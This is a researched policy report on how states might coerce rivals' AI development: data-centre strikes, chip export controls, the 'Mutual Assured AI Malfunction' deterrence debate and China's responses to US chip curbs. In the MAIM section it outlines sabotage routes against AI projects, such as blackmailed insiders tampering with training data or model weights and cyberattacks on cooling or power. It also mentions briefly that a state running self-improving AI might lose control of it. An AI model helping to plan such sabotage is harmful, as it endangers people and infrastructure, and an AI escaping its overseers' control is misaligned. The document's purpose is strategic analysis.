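# How states respond to threats of coercive action against AI development infrastructure

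## What can be threatened and how a target can respond

A handful of companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in very large data centres that hold many thousands of specialised chips. Governments increasingly see these systems as a source of military and economic power, so a rival state has reasons to attack the data centres, withhold the chips, or target the people who work with them.

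Suppose a government learns that a rival may fire missiles at its largest AI data centre or cut off the centre's supply of chips. The government could rush to finish its most important work before the rival acts. It could hide the work, spread it over several sites, or put it under concrete. It could also look for other suppliers, threaten the rival in return, or make a deal.

No government is publicly known to have attacked a data centre to stop the training of a leading AI model. The available evidence comes from related cases: American controls on chip exports, the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, and decades of bombing, sabotage and sanctions against factories and nuclear programmes. How far those cases apply to AI development depends on what it requires.

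### What a rival can attack or withhold

An AI model needs processing power, or compute, at two stages. The first is training, when chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the numbers that make up the model. A single training run often lasts months. The second is inference, when the trained model answers questions and carries out tasks. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), companies prefer to put inference near users to reduce delay, while training can be done almost anywhere with enough power.

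A strike on a training cluster would delay the next model but leave today's models working. A strike on inference sites would interrupt a service at once, though the owner might move the work to other machines. Developers also use existing models in research on new ones, so losing inference sites could delay new models too. The balance of energy use between training and inference is disputed. Brookings contrasts the International Energy Agency's judgement that AI's energy use has shifted decisively towards inference with a 2025 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, which called the trend unclear.

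Chips are the easiest part of AI infrastructure to withhold, because few firms can make the best ones. Advanced manufacturing is concentrated in Taiwan, and the factories depend on machines that only a few companies build. A government with influence over these firms can deny a rival finished chips, access to existing factories, or the tools to build its own. Denying the tools takes longer to have an effect, but it keeps the rival from making its own replacements. None of these measures stops chips that are already installed, whereas a missile strike would destroy them. Some chips also get past embargoes, and a standalone Nvidia H100 is small enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

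AI data centres still depend on some components made in China. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this dependence as a chokepoint that an adversary could exploit.

A data centre needs elaborate cooling and electricity, often on the scale of gigawatts. An attacker can take a large cluster offline without reaching the chips by disabling the transformers, generators or cooling systems. Some of that equipment stands outside the main building or is part of a power grid that someone else owns.

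A model is a set of files containing its weights, which a RAND newsletter describes as the numeric variables that represent everything the model has learned. A company that keeps a copy elsewhere still has the model if it loses the data center. But a thief can also copy the files, and the owner may not notice because the originals stay in place.

People can also be targets. Karl Mueller, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, wrote a chapter on attacks against AI development for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He lists possible targets ranging from researchers to investors, and means ranging from missiles and cyberattack to assassination and psychological warfare. A state can also apply pressure through the public. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) raises the possibility of information campaigns that feed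 local resentment of data centres and of the power and water projects that serve them. Such a campaign could draw on existing opposition in the United States, where some counties have moratoriums on new construction.

### Why a believed threat can still fail

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to change what another state does, so it works only if the target chooses to comply. A threat to destroy a data centre stops the work there only if the owner gives in, whereas a raid that destroys it stops the work regardless of what the owner decides.

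Deterrence aims to keep a state from starting something, for example by threatening to attack if it begins a training run. Compellence aims to make a state stop or reverse what it is already doing, for example by threatening to attack unless it shuts the run down. The two are hard to separate with AI because the leading companies train models more or less continuously. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) present this as deterrence, but a state with a programme under way might well take it as a demand to stop.

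A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, while a pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an assault that seems imminent. Mueller deliberately defines preventive attack loosely to include cyberattacks and other means related to armed force, but he excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition. His definition therefore covers a missile strike on a chip factory but not an ordinary export ban, though both can be used to coerce. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask when the prospect of AGI might tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival.

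Every coercive threat also needs an assurance, a believable promise that the harm will not follow if the target complies. The economist Thomas Schelling's example was "One more step and I shoot", which gives the other person a choice only if stopping means not being shot. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that scholars have studied threats extensively but neglected assurances. One of its examples is China's entry into the Korean War. When American forces crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, Mao concluded that war with the United States was coming regardless of what China did, and he dismissed later American promises of restraint.

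A little algebra makes the target's problem plainer. Let V be what the target loses by giving up its programme, and H the harm the rival can do. Let p be the chance of suffering that harm after defiance, and q the chance of suffering it after compliance. If the target simply weighs expected losses, it complies only when

(p − q) × H > V.

A government may believe a threat and still carry on with its AI programme. If it expects a 90 per cent chance of attack if it refuses to comply (p) and a 60 per cent chance even if it complies (q), a harm of 100 counts for only 30, which is less than the 40 at which it values the programme. Making the threat more frightening may not help. If a show of force raises p to 100 per cent but also raises q to 75 per cent, the pressure to comply falls to 25.

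Cebul and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey experiment. They presented a national sample of Americans with a hypothetical confrontation with China and varied China's relative power and its record of restraint. Greater power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so, while a record of restraint restored some of the assurances' credibility. The result supports the reasoning, but it doesn't show what a cabinet would do, because the respondents were members of the public reacting to a hypothetical scenario.

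Assurance is harder in compellence than in deterrence. A state making a deterrent threat only has to promise to continue the restraint it has already shown, while a state that demands the closure of a data centre has to persuade the target that it will not demand the chips or the model weights next.

A believed threat can also fail because V is too large. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that Russia's ultimatum over Ukraine, however serious, gave NATO no reason to concede, because an invasion would leave the alliance no worse off than conceding would. AI may produce an extreme version of this, since leaders who think that falling behind endangers their state's survival will accept a great deal of damage to avoid it. As Mueller stresses, whether they expect AGI to bring such power matters more than whether it really would.

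### Seven responses

The threatened government in the opening example has seven kinds of options. The table shows how each applies to the two threats.

| Response | Meaning | Facing a strike on the data centre | Facing a chip cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Putting more money, people or urgency into the programme | Finish the training run before an attack comes | Put the chips in hand to work on the most urgent project |
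| Concealment | Keeping the programme's existence, place, size or progress from the rival | Disguise the site or its purpose | Buy through intermediaries |
| Dispersal | Spreading the programme over several sites so that no single attack can end it | Split the work among several data centres | Little direct use, unless some sites lie in countries that can still buy chips |
| Hardening | Protecting a site with burial, stronger construction, air defence, cybersecurity or spare equipment | Bury the site and store spare transformers | Keep spare chips for those that fail |
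| Substitution | Replacing goods that a rival can withhold with domestic or third-country supplies | Find repair parts that the attacker does not control | Develop domestic chips |
| Counter-threat | Threatening or imposing costs on the coercing state | Promise retaliation | Withhold minerals or components in return |
| Cooperation | Accepting limits, inspection or realignment in return for relief, access or security | Agree to inspections or a cap on training | Accept conditions on who may use the chips |

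Governments can combine these responses, and companies may act on their own. A state might bury one site, rent capacity abroad and open talks, while a cloud provider in the same country moves its customers' work somewhere safer.

Mueller groups the ways of averting an attack into three strategies. "Protect and preempt" means making an attack unlikely to succeed by concealing, hardening or dispersing the targets. It can also include striking the rival's means of attack first, which in the table's terms is carrying out a counter-threat. Most of the cost comes up front. The defender also has many things to protect, and an attacker can choose any that remain exposed. Some attacks on AI would cost so little that a rival might try them even if they were unlikely to succeed.

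"Threaten and respond" means deterring an attack by threatening consequences that outweigh the benefits. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare a detailed, largely classified plan of responses, such as sanctions, to theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure, and issue a shorter, vaguer public statement. Mueller warns that a rival may doubt that anyone would start a large war over a small act of sabotage, and that the victim may be unable to prove who did it. An explicit red line makes the threat firmer, but the rival also learns how far it can safely go.

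"Reassure and reward" means making restraint more attractive to the rival. Mueller has in mind what the threatened state offers a would-be attacker, such as shared technology or openness about its plans. This overlaps with cooperation, which also includes what the threatened state gives up to obtain relief. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a leading state might lower the risk of preventive war merely by making its rivals more confident that it would not override their interests.

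Substitution fits poorly in this scheme, which deals with attacks and barely covers embargoes. Acceleration does not fit at all, because racing ahead does not avert an attack. Mueller warns that it may also make reassurance harder. The threatened state may still race if it thinks it can reach its goal first.

Some responses undermine others. Inspectors cannot verify a site whose existence is secret, and a state that makes its data centres invulnerable can no longer offer their vulnerability as a guarantee of good behaviour. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that mutual threats of sabotage stay stable only while each side can see and reach the other's projects. Concealment and hardening weaken both conditions, and a rival that expects to lose the ability to strike has a reason to strike sooner.

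Spare capacity and quick repair are less provocative because they do little to help their owner attack anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases its advice to Washington largely on this kind of resilience, together with defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It presents the strategy as a way to avoid disaster during the transition to AGI, rather than to win the race.

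### Telling a response from business as usual

The same questions apply to every case, whether it concerns a reactor, a ball-bearing factory or a data centre. What did the coercing state threaten, and why? What did the target do, and what would it probably have done without the threat? How much time and money did the response take?

The hardest thing to establish is usually what the target would have done without the threat. Successful deterrence cannot be observed directly, according to an Atlantic Council analysis, because a state that does not act may never have intended to. Backing down under coercion is easier to observe, but a government may already have wanted to drop an expensive programme and used the threat as an excuse.

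Responses to threats are harder to identify in AI because ordinary commerce produces many of the same signs. Companies spread data centres across regions to find electricity and to be near customers. Some analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass a trillion dollars by 2027, which would look like acceleration even without a threat. Dispersal or higher spending counts as a response only if evidence ties it to the threat. The first thing to check is timing, because a plan or budget that predates the threat weakens the claim. Internal records of why leaders acted are better evidence, where they exist. Other useful checks are comparing the target with similar states that faced no threat and seeing whether it changed course again once the danger passed.

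The cost of concrete and air defence is fairly easy to find, but slower work may be the larger loss. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes heavily protected sites for running models and accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access in exchange. Those limits would suit an emergency service better than a research team that changes its code every day. Barnett and Scher list how long a state would need to make its own AI chips, or to replace a lost data centre, as open research questions. The answers affect how one scores a case, because a programme that survives an embargo but finishes two years late may have given the coercing state most of what it wanted.

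## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. They say they are describing a dynamic between major powers, not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare their work to Cold War studies of mutual assured destruction, which did not recommend nuclear war. But they also give advice, including that states should develop more ways to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes between the forecast that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone and the recommendation that the United States and China should advance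 slowly together under that threat. A government could accept the forecast but, instead of following the recommendation, fortify its data centres.

### From espionage to missiles

"Superintelligence Strategy" bases its case for deterrence on the possibility of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and design their own successors. It gives the example of an AI that works at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. The state running them might gain power that no rival could match, or it might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they have reason to intervene before they know which will happen.

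Under the proposal, states could start with espionage, which might require only an unpatched flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging service Slack. The next step is covert sabotage. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, could tamper with training data or model weights, and hackers could make chips fail more often. States could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then to missile strikes on the data centres or their power supply. The most severe step is to attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

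Some actions on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder can slow a project without coercing its owner. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so engineers may mistake sabotage for an ordinary bug. The owner is then under no pressure, because they don't know that anyone objects.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threatened state to give up its bid for dominance, mainly because they think it cannot protect the project. They estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and that the whole effort would cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the state values. They argue that the likely result is a standoff in which states still want better AI and so have a reason to choose cooperation, one of the seven responses in the previous section,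 by accepting inspections that lower the risk of attack. Eventually the powers might use AI to improve AI slowly, under joint supervision.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the standoff as unlikely to stay calm by itself and proposes several measures to stabilise it. Governments would agree on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyber weapons would make missiles unnecessary, and building data centres in remote places would keep cities away from any strikes. Inspectors, perhaps AI systems that report only whether a site complies, would distinguish dangerous research from consumer services. States would also agree not to fortify their largest data centres, following the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable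 to the other.

The threatened state would take a considerable risk by leaving its most valuable facilities exposed and trusting its rivals to sabotage them only to stop a bid for dominance. The proposal even advises against trying to keep AI secrets from a superpower's spies, on the grounds that this would take years and drive away foreign researchers.

### No clear threshold for attack

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The United States could openly and gradually add chips and lengthen its training runs without ever giving China an obvious moment to attack.

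Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the recursion itself can serve as a line, since disruption is clearly warranted, they say, if a huge fleet of AIs is engineering the next generation on its own. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe: nobody has told Russia exactly which actions would get one of its jets shot down over a NATO country, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. If talks fail, the target can learn where the line is from the first acts of sabotage.

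Ambiguity probably deters some attacks, but the recursion is a less convenient threshold than it sounds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that its early stages are arguably already visible in the work coding agents do for AI engineers. There are many stages between agents that write code under supervision and a fleet of agents that needs no supervision, and a company could claim to be at almost any of them.

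David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections run to months or years, and that inspections would let states set earlier lines with more margin. An earlier line gives rivals more time, but it also covers more ordinary research, so the target has to give up more to comply.

### Judging a rival's progress

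Governments can use satellites to find large data centres, but not to detect better algorithms. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model, R1, needed far less money and infrastructure than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold argues that intelligence agencies can miss important advances if they watch mainly chips and buildings.

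States can see a threat where there is none. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, the United States mistakes this for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly, and American sabotage leads to retaliation. Gathering better intelligence is also risky, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the work too. The target has good reason to spread false information that makes its programme look less advanced, which Arnold calls rational for China even though it would destabilise the arrangement. At worst, each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first.

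Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this, but they say that a race to superintelligence would have the same problems without MAIM. They argue that frightened states would attack sooner without agreed escalation ladders and inspections. This is a fair reason to prefer their proposals to an unmanaged race, but it is less reassuring to a target deciding whether to comply.

In the notation of the previous section, mistaken attacks raise q, the chance that the target suffers harm even after complying. Inspections could lower q. Arnold objects that the AI tools meant to carry them out do not exist yet, while Hendrycks and Khoja call the early work on verification promising. Having more rivals also raises q, because under MAIM one frightened state is enough to trigger sabotage, and an agreement between the United States and China would not bind Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with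 a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

It is also not always clear who is making the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who the saboteur is. That may be true for a state deciding whether to start a project, but a state that wants to settle after an anonymous attack needs to know whom to negotiate with.

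### Racing, hiding or hardening

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then writing for RAND, raised a more basic objection. Halting an AI programme costs a state about as much as having a rival destroy it, since it loses the programme either way. If that loss is the only harm, H equals V in the earlier condition for compliance, (p − q) × H > V, which becomes

p − q > 1.

Two probabilities can differ by at most one, so a state with nothing else at stake does at least as well, and possibly much better, by continuing its AI project. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that achieves superintelligence before the attack could use it to block the attack.

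Hendrycks and Khoja respond by tying the threat only to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that the target could comply and keep the rest of its AI. Suppose the whole programme is worth 100 to the target and forgoing the recursion is a loss of 40. A threat to destroy the whole programme then works if p exceeds q by more than 0.4. Threatening other assets as well reduces the required gap.

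This fixes the logic for a government that sees the recursion as one research method among several, but a government that expects the recursion to decide who dominates the century will value it at much closer to 100. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States may not want to give up a potential bid for dominance at all. They also warn that its leaders could struggle to defend a negotiated slowdown at home, where opponents would call it giving in to blackmail.

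They also sketch one possible form of defiance, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI development, and make its progress so hard to read that a rival could not judge when or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines. Mazarr argues that neither country can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

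Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage can slow a state's AI research even if the state does not give in at once, because defences take money and time that would otherwise go into research. If the state keeps hardening its sites and refuses to negotiate, they argue, its rivals learn that it is hostile and can consider stronger measures.

When a company tightens security against thieves, other states may think its government is preparing to break out of the standoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), see a danger in hardening projects even if no state misreads the purpose. Once projects can resist cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains, and they consider that dangerously unstable.

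According to Delaney, what a threatened government should do depends on whether it prefers MAIM or a race. If it prefers MAIM, it should put its data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what it is doing and do not need missiles. If it prefers to race, it should harden its data centres now and invest in training models across many sites. A later section covers the engineering question of whether large AI projects can be hidden or dispersed.

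### War between nuclear powers

According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders would have to weigh that risk before crippling an American data centre, and a missile strike on one would be even more dangerous. They might choose to risk American dominance, which is uncertain, rather than nuclear war. If American leaders expect them to reason this way, the threat of sabotage will not deter the United States. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that both sides would instead watch each other with near-paranoia, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

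Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that escalating in small steps gives both sides time to back down. They also expect international norms to change as officials grasp what is at stake, so that a bid for total dominance would count as aggression and sabotaging it would count as self-defence. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

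Norms may well shift, but MAIM's proponents also cite American hints of nuclear retaliation as evidence that vague threats can prevent cyberattacks on the power grid. If those hints work, they should also discourage a cyberattack on a power plant that feeds an American data centre, and such attacks are a middle rung of MAIM's own escalation ladder. Espionage and quiet tampering avoid this problem, but they are the measures least likely to stop a determined government.

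Mazarr argues that peace during the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after being hit, whereas MAIM rests on a readiness to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two differ in structure and compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI development. They would back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and enough dispersal, protection and spare capacity that an attack would gain little. His case assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state can impose its will. If he is wrong, promises will carry less weight because, as *Demonstrating Restraint* explains, a state that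 gains overwhelming power may no longer care about the costs that had held it to its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* also warns that a state's intentions may change once domination becomes possible, so sincerity today is only partly reassuring.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give no probability for sabotage, but they write as though it were close to certain. They say states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" and call MAIM the default. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, examined three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war, and judged the probability low in absolute terms. *Demonstrating Restraint* places these two groups at opposite ends of the range of opinion.

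In Burdette and Demelash's framework, much of the risk of attack comes from what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI quotes their finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, expect the change to be rapid, and think the first state to get there will keep its lead. "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, makes roughly these assumptions about superintelligence, which helps to explain why it predicts attacks. Mazarr rejects most of them. Much of the disagreement over sabotage is therefore about how AI will develop, which studying past wars will not settle.

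The two camps also differ on who would attack whom. In the MAIM account, a state that is falling behind sabotages the leader. Burdette and Demelash find an attack more likely when a state already has a monopoly on AGI and wants to keep it. They repeat this conclusion in a later version of the work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The threatened state would then be the follower, and it would have less reason to comply than a leader would, because stopping would leave its rival as the only state with AGI.

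### How China might answer an American project

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, turns the MAIM forecast into three conditions and estimates each. He gives about 70 per cent to the first, that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By that he means the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it will sabotage American AI badly enough to cause at least six months' delay at about 60 per cent. And if it does so, he gives another 60 per cent to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Together,

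0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Delaney thinks there is about a one-in-four chance that events will follow the MAIM forecast. On the same figures, there is about a 17 per cent chance that China carries out damaging sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's judgements about unprecedented events, and the conditions affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. The estimates are still useful because they show that Delaney considers defiance a serious possibility even after attacks begin.

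Delaney's case for Chinese sabotage rests largely on distrust of the United States, which has sometimes pursued regime change. It is hard to see what promise could bind the United States once it had overwhelming power. China would probably begin with cyberattacks, or with unattributed acts such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Delaney also lists assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear detonations, in decreasing order of likelihood.

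China might also decide not to attack because it expects to copy American advances quickly or steal the models, which would keep the American lead too small to justify an attack. A chip shortage could prevent this from working, since stolen models still need hardware to run on. Or China might not see the danger in time. Delaney reports that influential people there are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

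He thinks a settlement would appeal to Americans because they care more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning an AI race. China might make a settlement easier to accept by limiting its own programme in return. Washington could also make the slowdown easier to accept politically by presenting it as its own decision, taken because of safety concerns, though outsiders would then struggle to tell whether coercion had worked. The United States might refuse if its projects could continue underground or across scattered sites, or if it thought China was bluffing, as China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

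Both accounts treat each country as a single decision-maker, although private companies run the leading American projects. Chinese analysts may not distinguish much between these companies and the American government. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on how Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The writers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. An American company could therefore become a target even if the government had little to do with its work.

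Early in 2026 Mazarr saw no sign that either the American or the Chinese government was thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. He writes that most reports on official thinking in China described experts who expected gradual competition and did not see a moment of grave strategic disadvantage approaching. These experts cared about putting AI to use as well as having the best model, and they saw long-term advantages in open-source systems. These are Western readings of Chinese views on AI in general, not of a Chinese response to MAIM. Rendall and colleagues similarly judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr cautions that this could change if one side came to see a single, profound threshold ahead.

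## China's response to American chip controls

The United States has withheld its best AI chips from China since October 2022. Chinese companies have responded by stockpiling chips, smuggling them and renting them in other countries. The Chinese government has paid for domestic replacements, restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers need, and discouraged purchases from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips. China's AI companies have kept improving their models, and analysts disagree about whether the controls slowed their progress or sped it up.

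### Four years of controls and reversals

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, restricting sales to China of the fastest chips and the machines that make them. BIS later said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or produce chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia kept its Chinese customers by designing slightly weaker chips that met the limits, and in October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover those chips too. It dropped its test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and adopted one based on performance density, or processing power relative to the chip's size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS also required licences for sales to more countries, citing reports that chips were reaching China through those countries.

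In December 2024 BIS turned to China's own chip production. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor (Covington, 2024), and more manufacturing tools. It also added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, the Entity List (Kelley Drye, 2024). BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that it aimed to further impair China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and AI.

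American policy then alternated between tighter and looser controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In April the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to fit the earlier limits. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In May the administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the administration also warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's AI chips might violate American law. Washington cleared the H20 for sale again that summer, and in December President Trump said he would also allow the more powerful H200.

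Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed H200 applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold for use in America. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials also seem to have hoped that selling China an older chip would weaken its effort to replace Nvidia, while the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained unavailable to it.

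In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again, this time to stop Chinese companies from avoiding them by renting American chips in third countries. The government was divided over the rule, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Later that month, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would go further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026).

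### Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips

The controls came in stages, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $5 billion worth of the weaker Nvidia chips made for China. BIS restricted those chips two months later. A stockpile keeps existing projects going, but it becomes less useful as models need more computing power and rivals move to newer chips.

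Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Court cases account for far fewer. In one of the larger cases, American prosecutors said in December 2025 that a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which would be about 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reported that by September 2026 smugglers were still getting Nvidia's most sophisticated chips into China, though in modest quantities.

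Renting chips abroad was easier, and many companies thought it was legal. In 2023 BIS barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly say that this covered renting such a company chips that stayed in a country like Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that shipments to Malaysia rose by 366 per cent in 2025, when the authorities began to crack down on smuggling.

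For about a year, Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China could also buy the chips directly. In 2026, BIS announced that it would enforce its licence requirement against them. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that the subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of chips by then, while NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* said the number was unclear.

The November 2026 rule restricts chip rentals. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under American arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit equals about 758 H100s, far fewer than companies use to train a leading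 model. According to the National Law Review article, the rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies could in principle still rent chips there.

By late November the Chinese developer Zhipu had reportedly postponed model releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and data centres in Asia had spare capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* linked both reports to the crackdown. The reports suggest that rented chips had mattered a great deal, though a postponed release can have many other causes. Existing providers also have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so any shortage this early would mean that data-centre owners had cut off customers before they had to.

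### Building a domestic supply

Huawei, a telecommunications company that the United States blacklisted in 2019, designs China's leading AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes them. Both have government support. Huawei received 7.3 billion yuan in government grants in 2023, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026). China's third national chip fund began in May 2024 with $47.5 billion to invest in SMIC and Chinese chip-equipment makers, among others. Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, adds that Shanghai and other cities had begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from domestic suppliers.

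In 2026, Huawei aimed to produce roughly 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips and expected its AI chips to bring in about $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The 2026 figures are targets, and Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Western observers often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

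Each Huawei chip is also much weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei has announced a speed of a thousand trillion eight-bit operations a second for its Ascend 950 series, which gives a TPP of about 8,000. That is half the TPP of an H100 and less than a quarter of the 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200. By this measure, 750,000 Huawei chips would equal about 380,000 H100s or 167,000 B200s. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together, and it plans clusters of up to 100,000. A large Huawei cluster can do as much arithmetic as a smaller Nvidia cluster, but it needs more electricity and more communication between chips.

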